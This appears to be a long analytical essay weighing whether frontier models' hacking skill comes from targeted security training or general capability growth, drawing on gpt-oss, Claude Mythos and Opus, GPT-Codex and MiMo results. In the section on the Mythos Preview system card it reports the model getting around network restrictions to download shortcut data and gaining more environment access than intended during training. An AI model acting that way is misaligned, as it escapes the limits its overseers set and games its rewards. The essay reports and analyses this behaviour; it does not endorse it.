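Training on security challenges hardly raised the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as good at hacking as they could. Anyone can train an open-weight model further once it is public, and OpenAI wanted to know beforehand how capable it might become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

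The model was already a competent agent. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active for each token. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about coding, maths and science problems, and had also taught it to run Python code and browse the web. It scored 62% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

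### Training on 264 challenges

The researchers sorted public CTF challenges into high school, collegiate and professional levels, plus a group without a level, and trained the model on all but the professional ones. The 264 training challenges covered cryptography, reverse engineering, binary exploitation, forensics and web attacks. The model practised in a terminal with security tools installed, and the researchers used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

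They used Cybench to decide when to stop training. A model that trains too long on a small set of tasks can keep improving on those tasks while getting worse at new ones, and its score on separate tasks shows when this starts. For the final test, they held back the professional challenges and five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the confidence intervals, so it could be due to chance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, though the trained model was only three points behind, according to the model card.

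In the ranges, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, while the model card reports none. The results may differ because they come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss.

### What these scores could miss

Wallace and colleagues resampled the attempts at each challenge but not the challenges themselves, so their confidence intervals don't account for chance in which challenges ended up in the test. They call these 95% intervals, but cutting at the 5th and 95th percentiles, as they describe, gives 90% intervals. The training could have added a few points on professional challenges or nothing at all.

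The main score, pass@12, can also miss improvements in reliability. If training raised the success rate on a challenge from 30% to 60% per attempt, pass@12 would rise only from 98.6% to almost 100%. The experiment shows that training let the model solve few new professional challenges, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model became more reliable on challenges it could already solve.

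The zero scores on the range tests are even less informative. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each test, according to the model card, and a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would fail all 30 about a fifth of the time.

### Imitation and extra attempts

The researchers trained gpt-oss to copy successful attempts by a precursor to o3, but this did not improve its score either. It also did not improve when they had gpt-oss first put the examples into its own words, in case the other model's style was getting in the way. Having the model propose several commands at each step and pick the best helped only a little. None of these additions raised the score by more than four percentage points.

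An attacker could also simply try again and again. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If α is below 1, each extra attempt helps less than the one before, because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

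An invented example shows how flat such a curve is. If p were 20%, independent attempts would reach 75% after six or seven attempts. If reaching 75% took 367 attempts instead, α would be about 0.31, and 12 attempts would be worth only about two independent ones.

The researchers call the estimate naive. The model card mentions 16 attempts per challenge, and if they fitted the curve to those, the estimate extends it more than twentyfold. The slow growth is still informative, because it is what one would expect if the model could solve some professional challenges fairly reliably and almost never solved the others.

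### Was general agent skill the limit?

Wallace and colleagues explain the small gain by looking at how the model failed. Most of the failures they saw were not specific to security:

- It managed time badly, for instance by misjudging how long a tool could run before it timed out, or by waiting on slow commands.
- It made mistakes in using its tools, such as parsing errors.
- It underused the hints it received in the ranges.
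- It dropped promising approaches too early, or gave up and guessed the answer.

OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that a little extra training on security challenges did not make much difference.

They could also rule out two other explanations for the rise in score. The original model never refused the cyber tests, so its scores already reflected ability rather than willingness. Web access added little. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

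The diagnosis is plausible, but it doesn't explain why practice in a terminal didn't teach gpt-oss to manage its time and tools better. Small models also failed through bad habits, and a few hundred examples or training steps fixed many of them. Presumably OpenAI's earlier training had already removed gpt-oss's easily fixed faults, and the rest needed far more than 264 challenges. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

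It is also not always clear which failures are general. A timeout error clearly is, but dropping a promising approach is less clear, because recognising that an approach is promising takes a good deal of security knowledge. An expert may persist where a novice gives up because the expert recognises the weakness. Wallace and colleagues describe common types of failure without giving counts, so it is hard to say how many were ambiguous in this way.

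General agent skill may be more than one skill. The larger SWE-agent-LM did worse on CTF tasks than the ordinary model of the same size, although Zhuo and colleagues note that it could still follow basic instructions.

### Why this doesn't prove the skill was a by-product

OpenAI's result matches what the by-product view predicts, but the experiment measured what more CTF training would add, not where the model's existing skill came from. OpenAI describes the earlier training problems as drawn from "coding, math, science, and more". If "more" included security challenges, the extra ones may have added little because the model had already learned most of what it could from such challenges.

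The training may also have been too weak. Zhuo and colleagues got their ten-point gain on a 32-billion-parameter model from examples covering only 274 challenges, so the small total of 264 is less of a concern than how many of those challenges were useful. The original gpt-oss already did well on high school puzzles. If it solved one 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts would be all successes, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under a method like GRPO.

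At the other extreme, a model may be too weak to earn any reward. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), a paper on vulnerability detection, reinforcement learning applied directly to a 7-billion-parameter model produced almost no growth in reward. When the same model first learned by imitation how to query its code-analysis tool and write a proper report, the reward climbed steadily. The gpt-oss model didn't need such help with easy puzzles, but it may have learned just as little from the hardest challenges in its training set. Its training included no professional challenges or ranges.

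The training content was also limited. Wallace and colleagues note that they had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Their result, which comes from one model, is about CTF training and doesn't show how much practice on real software would add.

Outside reviewers checked the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and reports that OpenAI implemented five of the seven suggestions for drawing out more capability. But OpenAI had asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days, which ruled out collecting a much larger set of challenges.

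### Do weaker models gain more?

Of the three models that Zhuo and colleagues trained on real CTF attempts, the largest gained most. Their results therefore don't show that the benefit of security training shrinks as models improve, although the studies with large gains mostly used weaker models.

Two other experiments began with models that had already learned the kind of task being trained. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, a model that had learned by imitation to gain administrator rights succeeded in 76% of new test runs. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 87% and 90%, depending on the reward, though these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of several checkpoints. Further training led to overfitting, the same problem OpenAI used Cybench to avoid. Success on new scenarios fell while success on the training scenarios stayed high. With one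 version of the reward, success on new scenarios ended at 75%, no better than before reinforcement learning.

*MiMo-V2.6*, from Xiaomi, reports a similar gain for a 9-billion-parameter model. Training the model to imitate Xiaomi's larger models on coding, office, visual and security tasks raised its score at triggering known bugs from 5.7% to 31.3%. Reinforcement learning on only security tasks, about 1,000 of them, then raised the score to 47.0%. The second step is more relevant here because the model had already learned to act as an agent.

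| Study | Starting model | What the test was like | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Same kind as training, easy | About 35% to 88–90% (eight tries) |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | Mixed, from high school to professional | 22% to 32% (one try) |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 9 billion, after imitation | Same kind as training | 31% to 47% (average of three tries) |
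| *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* | Already at 76% after imitation | Same kind as training | 76% to 87–90% (one run of up to 20 rounds) |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, 117 billion | Harder than training | Slight gain, within the margin of error (12 tries) |

These studies differ in more than the strength of the starting model. OpenAI also set the hardest test relative to its training. It did not report how the trained model did on collegiate challenges, because those were in the training set, so nobody outside the company knows how much the model improved on new challenges of the same difficulty, and the improvement could have been substantial. The table supports the narrower conclusion that security training reliably improves the skill a model practises, but improves it less, or not measurably, on harder tasks.

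### Larger models and real bugs

Xiaomi's big models, which practised on far more security tasks than gpt-oss did, show the same split. The smaller version, Flash, has 310 billion parameters, and the larger one is called Pro. Both practised triggering known bugs but not exploiting them. The last row gives a coding test for comparison:

| Test | Previous Pro model | New Flash | New Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
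| CyberGym (trigger a known bug) | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| ExploitBench (exploit development) | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym (exploit development) | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| DeepSWE (long coding tasks) | 19.0% | 67.9% | 71.9% |

Comparing the old Pro model with the new one can't isolate the effect of security training, because the coding score almost quadrupled as well. Comparing the two new models is more useful. They are equally good at the skill they practised and almost equally good at coding, but Pro scores about twice as high as Flash on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. Something that came with the larger model, perhaps broader knowledge, made a great difference to exploit development and none to triggering bugs. These are scores for the finished models, after a further stage in which Xiaomi combined skills from several specialised ones, so that stage may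 account for part of the gap. (Xiaomi also corrected faults in CyberGym, so its scores there aren't comparable with other companies'.)

OpenAI's later models fit the idea that the ability to work well for a long time was a bottleneck. Three months after the release of gpt-oss, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored far higher than GPT-5 on the company's CTF tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI connected its models' recent cyber gains with their ability to work longer on their own. gpt-oss had lacked time management and persistence. But the scores compare two finished products, so any security training the newer one received would account for part of the difference.

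## What have developers said about where the skill came from?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both credited their models' hacking skill to general progress, but they have also worked on making models better at security. Their statements are useful because only the developers know which tasks their models were trained on. But the statements are short, come mostly from product announcements, and depend on words such as "explicitly" and "directly" that neither company defines.

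### Anthropic's work on defensive skills

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* described the skill Claude models had so far shown on CTF challenges as one of the "byproducts of developing generally useful AI assistants". It called this an example of emergent abilities, which it defined as skills that smaller models lacked and that were "not necessarily an explicit target of model training". This definition combines the two common meanings of "emergent", and the words "not necessarily" allow for some deliberate training.

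Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic stopped relying on general progress alone and had a small research team work on the model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities in code and to test simulated security infrastructure for weaknesses. The team avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware. Anthropic doesn't describe the team's methods, but they presumably included training, since the company says the results show up in the model itself.

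Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier Claude models on security tests. Given ten tries at each of 37 Cybench tasks, it solved 76.5%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9%. It had a higher success rate with one try than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, had with ten. It also found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of the software projects in CyberGym, compared with about 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.

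Cybench tasks often require exploiting a weakness as well as finding it. The higher score could therefore mean that practice at defensive work carried over to attack, or that Sonnet 4.5 was a better model overall. The post has no results for a version of Sonnet 4.5 without the team's work, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic seems to have believed that cyber skill both emerges from general improvement and can be trained. After a preliminary experiment on patching, it wrote that "Claude develops cyber-related skills as it generally improves", and added that focused research could improve them further. In that experiment, 15% of Claude's patches matched the human-written ones, as judged by Claude.

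The post doesn't mention how many security tasks the team used, whether any were CTF challenges, or whether later models would get the same treatment. The last omission matters most because Anthropic's best-known claim about where hacking skill comes from is about a model it announced six months later.

### The claim about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote on Anthropic's behalf: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They described the capabilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

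Anthropic's main announcement that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026), called the model's cyber capabilities "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills" but left out the point about training. It cited the model's record scores on coding tests as an example. Those scores show that coding and hacking improved together, which would also have happened if Anthropic had trained the model on both.

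What the April claim rules out depends partly on the meaning of "these capabilities." Just before making it, Carlini and colleagues present two results that are mostly about exploits. The first is the Firefox experiment. For the second, Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the bottom two tiers and one in tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the bottom two tiers and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

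On a narrow reading, Anthropic claimed only that it hadn't trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. That would fit the limits Anthropic set for the Sonnet 4.5 team, and the model could still have had a lot of practice finding and patching flaws. Because Anthropic used the word "explicitly", the training could also have included CTF tasks, at least as a small part of the mix.

Anthropic was firmer in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, where it wrote that it had "intentionally avoided training" that model on cyber tasks. It could have used the same words about Mythos Preview in April if they had been true of that model. That it didn't may suggest Mythos Preview was trained on such tasks, or may just reflect who wrote each announcement.

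Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview doesn't establish whether the model's offensive cyber skill was trained or emergent. Its section on training data lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It then mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model behave according to Anthropic's principles. Neither description shows whether the model practised on security tasks.

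The system card does describe one kind of unplanned practice. Anthropic used an automated tool to review several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut in its task. In about 0.2%, it gained more access to its environment than intended, for instance by reaching a command line from an interface meant to prevent that.

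Even these tiny rates can add up over a large training run. In a run of a million episodes (an invented number), 0.2% would be 2,000 episodes, about four times the number of successful attempts in CTF-Dojo's training set. If such episodes earned rewards, the model was practising a security skill on tasks that had nothing to do with security. Anthropic doesn't say what share of them earned rewards, and it adjusted the training several times because of related behaviour in internal use. Still, a model can get some practice at hacking this way without its developer ever setting it a hacking task.

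### OpenAI's first direct training

OpenAI gave a similar account of its own models in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (December 2025), writing that general improvements "also translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity". It reported three jumps in a row on its professional CTF test, with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI adapted all three models for coding, so the pattern fits the idea that coding skill carries over to security. But OpenAI also listed stronger cybersecurity among the results of adapting GPT-5.2, and did not say whether the adaptation included security tasks.

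Seven weeks later, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI called the new model "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". This implies that earlier models weren't directly trained to find flaws, but it doesn't rule out that they practiced on CTF challenges. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss the previous August shows that the company already had hundreds of these challenges set up for reinforcement learning. The announcement doesn't describe the new training, including its size or whether it rewarded the model for exploiting the flaws it found.

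GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6% on CTF challenges, while its predecessor scored 67.4%. It would be easy to credit the vulnerability training with those ten points, but other scores in the same announcement also rose:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges | 67.4% | 77.6% | +10.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 64.0% | 77.3% | +13.3 |
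| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 38.2% | 64.7% | +26.5 |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 76.0% | 81.4% | +5.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 56.4% | 56.8% | +0.4 |

An agent solves most CTF challenges by typing commands, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for command-line work rose by more than its CTF score. Better command-line skills could therefore account for much or even all of the CTF gain. To measure the effect of the vulnerability training, OpenAI would have had to test a version of the model trained without it.

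The model's technical report makes the CTF gain look even less certain. On professional challenges, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports "no material change in peak CTF performance" from GPT-5.2-Codex. That result uses pass@12, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tries behind its 77.6%. If the 77.6% is a single-attempt score, the two results are compatible, since the new model would be more reliable on challenges its predecessor could already solve with enough tries but would solve few new ones.

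The two documents probably use different measures. OpenAI reported 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its CTF tests and then described GPT-5.2-Codex as a further jump, but a score of 67.4% on the same scale would be a drop.

The system card also has results from other security tests:

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (real flaws in web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 53% | 80% |
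| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: evasion | 52% | 53% |

The first model that OpenAI directly trained to find vulnerabilities improved most on long operations and hardly at all on the tests closest to that training. It passed 12 of 15 cyber range scenarios, up from eight, where a pass means at least one success in 16 trials. In one newly passed scenario, the model had to control a machine over an unreliable connection. OpenAI took this as a sign of better control and recovery over long tasks, which are general skills. In another newly passed scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program and find the flaw in it, so the vulnerability training may have helped there.

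These results don't show that the training failed. CVE-Bench left little room for improvement, and Irregular ran the two models in different harnesses. OpenAI may also have trained the model mainly to review source code, but withheld the source code in CVE-Bench.

### The case for targeted training

Some outsiders doubt Anthropic's explanation of where Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from. In *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, AI researcher Millidge (2026) suspects that the model was the first to get serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks and cyberdefence. Millidge has no inside information and calls the essay highly speculative.

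The argument starts from Mythos Preview's scores, which improved enormously in security, substantially in coding, and less in most other areas. According to Millidge, pretraining a bigger model brings broad but modest gains, while a sharp gain in one area usually comes from reinforcement learning on that kind of task, as happened earlier with maths and coding contests. Hacking suits this method because there is plenty of free software to practise on, and because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic also had coding environments and security tests that it could have adapted for training.

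Anthropic could have trained Mythos Preview to attack software, although that isn't evidence that it did. Carlini and colleagues explain that standard tools can reliably tell a real memory error from an imagined one, and that all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox after testing Opus 4.6 were real. Xiaomi has since trained models on a similar task. Getting a first success also looks manageable, since Opus 4.6 had already produced two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts.

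The spike is real but narrower than Millidge suggests. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and called Mythos Preview "a major advance in exploit development". The model improved less dramatically at reproducing known flaws in CyberGym, where it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's index of general capability also rose faster than before in the period leading up to Mythos Preview, so security was not the only area where progress sped up.

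The rise from two Firefox exploits to 181 also overstates the improvement. Anthropic's system card describes a test of 250 trials in which almost every successful run used the same two bugs, so the 181 exploits are mostly repeated solutions to a couple of problems. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it used four different bugs and Opus 4.6 used one, which is a clear improvement but far less than ninetyfold. In the crash test, minor crashes slightly more than doubled, while the number of programs fully taken over rose from zero to ten. General improvement can produce jumps like these when a test counts only complete successes.

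The spike also doesn't fit the simplest version of Millidge's theory. Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation, but with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had worked on finding and patching flaws and had avoided advanced exploitation. If Millidge is right, Anthropic abandoned that limit within six months and then published a misleading account of the result. That is possible, but a pattern of test scores is weak evidence for it.

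Millidge's rule that spikes come from targeted training is the hardest premise to check, because that requires models whose training is public. Experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues give it some support, since models improved substantially at skills such as solving logic puzzles only when they practised them. GPT-5.3-Codex is evidence against the rule, because OpenAI's announced vulnerability training produced no visible spike on the closest tests, although Millidge regards reinforcement learning as extremely effective on almost any task a company chooses.

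The essay also predicts that if training tasks mattered rather than model size, others should be able to reach Mythos Preview's level within about a year by giving existing open models similar training. Results from Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 model partly support this. It scored 17.8% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May 2026, though probably in a different harness. It has about a trillion parameters, a tenth or less of Millidge's guess for Mythos Preview.

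But Xiaomi's smaller model scored only 6.0%, so size seems to matter more than Millidge allowed. Because Xiaomi's security tasks didn't reward exploitation, its models' skill at exploitation was a by-product. Anthropic says something similar happened with Mythos Preview.

A compromise between the two accounts fits the evidence better than either extreme, though it is still a guess. Anthropic may have continued the defensive work it began with Sonnet 4.5 and given Mythos Preview practice at finding and fixing flaws. A much stronger general model could then have turned that practice into an ability to exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting. If this is what happened, their statement about training is true of exploits, and Millidge is right that security practice contributed.

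### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Mythos 5, released in June 2026, repeats the same general list of training data sources. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the details Anthropic has not disclosed about that model.

Anthropic has also disclosed little about the general improvements behind Mythos Preview. It attributes the faster rise in its capability index to advances by its human researchers, but has shared further details only with external reviewers because it considers them too sensitive to publish. Readers therefore can't judge how general the improvements were. A new way of training models to work for days on any task would support the by-product explanation, but a new supply of programming tasks full of security bugs would undermine it.

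Both companies have commercial reasons to keep such details from competitors. They also benefit from how they describe the skill. Anthropic's account makes Mythos Preview's hacking ability look like something the company discovered and responded to, rather than something it chose to build. OpenAI presented its vulnerability training alongside a security product and free code scanning for open-source projects, where deliberate training is a selling point. These interests don't make the statements false, but they are a reason not to infer more than the companies said.

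Xiaomi has been more specific about its security tasks, but its figures don't show how much of its models' skill came from them. Even developers have difficulty telling where their own models' skill came from. Anthropic knew what it had trained Claude Sonnet 5 to do, but it still hedged, writing in June 2026 that any cyber skill in the model "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training".

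## What happens when security training is left out or added?

The cleanest way to measure what security training contributes would be to train the same model twice, with and without security tasks. Comparing released models gives rougher evidence, because each differs from the last in many ways. Anthropic left deliberate security training out of Claude Opus 5, yet the model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, though still behind Anthropic's strongest model at exploit development. OpenAI gave several models extra security training, which helped on some tests but not on others.

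### Skill, refusal and filters

A model that doesn't help with an attack may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but refuse because its developer trained it to. A filter, which is a separate system that screens conversations, may also block the request. Refusals and filtering are easy to mistake for a lack of skill, and they aren't evidence of where a model's skill came from.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models respond to requests for advanced security work, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, responded to 1.5% of the requests with the filters ordinary customers get and 2.0% without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, responded to 95.0%. Almost all of the gap therefore came from GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals rather than the filters. The test counts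 responses rather than successful attacks, so it doesn't measure how much more skilled the cyber version is.

Anthropic uses two layers of filters on Opus 5. The first monitors the model's internal activity and sends anything it flags to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. The filters let customers look for flaws in source code but block exploit generation. They can also affect coding scores, because in Anthropic's run of Frontier-Bench, a general test that includes programming, the older Opus 4.8 took over whenever a filter stopped Opus 5.

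Anthropic turned these filters off for its own tests of Opus 5's hacking skill. Some refusals may have remained, but the scores are too high for refusals to have been common.

### An attempt to hold cyber skill back

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the week after it announced Mythos Preview. The company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them more than its other skills. It also reported that the model was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

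Coding skill evidently kept growing while Anthropic tried to hold cyber skill down, but it is much less clear that the attempt worked. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.7 was less advanced at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. However, Mythos Preview was more capable overall, so Opus 4.7 would probably have been behind at cyber tasks even without any special effort. Opus 4.7 certainly kept a good deal of cyber skill, since it came close to GPT-5.4 on AISI's expert tasks.

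### What Anthropic left out of Opus 5

Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a better test because Anthropic says it avoided cyber training altogether, as it had with Opus 4.8. The release post says the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, while the system card says "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks". The system card's statement would still be true if the ordinary coding work had accidentally included a few security tasks.

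In both versions, Anthropic left out security practice but not text about security. The training data included public information from the internet, and the model's knowledge runs to May 2026. Anthropic mentions general cleaning and filtering of this data but not the removal of security material. Some of the data also came from other AI models, which could have passed on security knowledge. Opus 5 therefore shows how far a model can get without deliberate security practice, but not without security knowledge.

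### Which skills stayed high

The system card compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest hacker at the time:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets fully taken over | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
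| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities reached, out of 16 | 5.6 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: average success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The OSS-Fuzz test uses about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets fully patched software and no hints about where a flaw might be, so a crash is a fair measure of its ability to find vulnerabilities. Opus 5 caused crashes about as often as Mythos 5 but took over fewer programs.

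Anthropic concludes from both the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but clearly worse at exploiting them. The Firefox test supports only the claim about exploitation, because the model starts with a set of known crashes. It gives partial credit for reaching an early stage of exploitation, and Opus 5 reached that stage almost as often as Mythos 5. Among the trials that reached it, Opus 4.8 completed the exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

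The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depends on the test. Opus 5 produced 31% as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox and 75% as many on ExploitBench. The OSS-Fuzz figure is the least reliable, since it compares only 4 successes with 13. Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 on ExploitGym when attempts are limited to two hours.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 matters more for the by-product view. Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for both models, yet from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, working Firefox exploits rose sixfold and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. If that is right, deliberate security training can't explain the increase. Opus 5 was also a much stronger general agent. It more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, and Anthropic reports that it was much better at checking its work and persisting until it succeeded.

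More recent training data is another possible cause. The Firefox and ExploitBench flaws are known, and Opus 5's training data may have described some of them. That explanation doesn't apply in the same way to OSS-Fuzz, where the software was fully patched and the share of targets with a crash still doubled.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on three ranges, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack. AISI judged Opus 5's overall performance on the ranges to be similar to that of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

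The Doing Life range is similar to The Last Ones but adds some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by then. Opus 5 got furthest, reaching step 22 of 23, but averaged fewer steps than the two Mythos models. On Cooling Tower, the industrial range, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

A model without deliberate security training can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold. Opus 5 compared less well with Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, where it scored 13 points lower. That benchmark's scenarios include simulated employees and monitoring that responds to the attacker, while AISI's ranges record alarms but don't act on them. Opus 5 may be weaker against targets that react, although nine scenarios are too few to be sure.

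### Is missing practice the reason for the gap?

If security skill needs its own training, a model without that training should fall behind models that code equally well. Opus 5 partly fits this. It came within 0.5% of Claude Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test, when Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest generally available model. It also matched or beat both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many other tests, but it trailed Mythos 5 in exploit development. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes part of its weakness at chaining exploits to the decision to avoid cyber training.

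That explanation assumes that Mythos 5 had such training, which Anthropic does not say in its account of Opus 5. The models also differ in other ways. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which weakly suggests that it is a smaller model. Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 in biology research, as well as in security.

Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 model is also far better than the smaller one at exploit development, although both practised the same security skill. Whatever else made the larger model better could also explain Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5. Opus 5's results therefore don't show how much of that lead, if any, is due to missing practice.

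Anthropic avoided cyber training for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which suggests the company thought it would have made them better at hacking. Opus 5 still produced working Firefox exploits in more than half of its trials, so a model can reach roughly that level without deliberate training. This makes Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was not explicitly trained for its cyber skills more believable, but doesn't prove it.

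### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI has instead released versions of its models with extra training for security work. These versions are hard to judge because the training usually changes refusals and skill at the same time.

GPT-5.4-Cyber, from April 2026, is a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026). TechRadar's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* reports that it refused fewer requests than GPT-5.4 and added reverse engineering. If a security team found it more useful than GPT-5.4, either change could be the reason.

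CyberMaterial reports that the June 2026 update to GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, up from 81.8% for an earlier preview. Machine Heart gave 81.8% as the score of ordinary GPT-5.5. If both are right, the preview was no better than the ordinary model at reproducing known flaws, which would be expected if it differed mainly in refusing less. But one outlet may have mislabelled the number.

GPT-5.5-Cyber beat ordinary GPT-5.5 by about 14 points on ExploitGym, which tests exploit development, and by about four on CyberGym, which tests reproducing flaws. It removed about a fifth of the ordinary model's failures on each test. The point gain was smaller on CyberGym because the ordinary model failed less often there.

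GPT-5.6-Cyber is the most useful case because OpenAI built it directly on GPT-5.6 Sol and compared the two. The extra training covered specialised tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and developing exploit chains, as well as reducing refusals. The results were mixed:

| Test | Better model |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym: turning known flaws into exploits | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Finding new flaws and judging how serious they are | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
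| Finding flaws and writing detailed reports | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ExploitBench: developing exploits for V8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI believes the cyber version lost the report-writing test because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. That is a weakness in communication more than in hacking. The ExploitBench result is harder to dismiss because exploit development was a skill OpenAI had trained. ExploitBench leaves more of the software's protections on than ExploitGym does and gives the model less information about the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer tokens and did better within the standard 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600 turns.

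GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason longer. Some of its advantage on the tests it won may therefore come from doing more work per task, and a limit on turns may have hurt it on ExploitBench. Refusals could have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on some tests, but they evidently didn't stop it from developing exploits on ExploitBench.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on some of the specialised tasks it was trained for, but not enough to reach "Critical", a higher level of cyber risk under the company's safety framework. This agrees with the gpt-oss experiment, in which extra CTF training added little to a model that was already a competent agent. Neither result shows what would happen without any security training. Six months before GPT-5.6-Cyber came out, OpenAI had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have had similar training.

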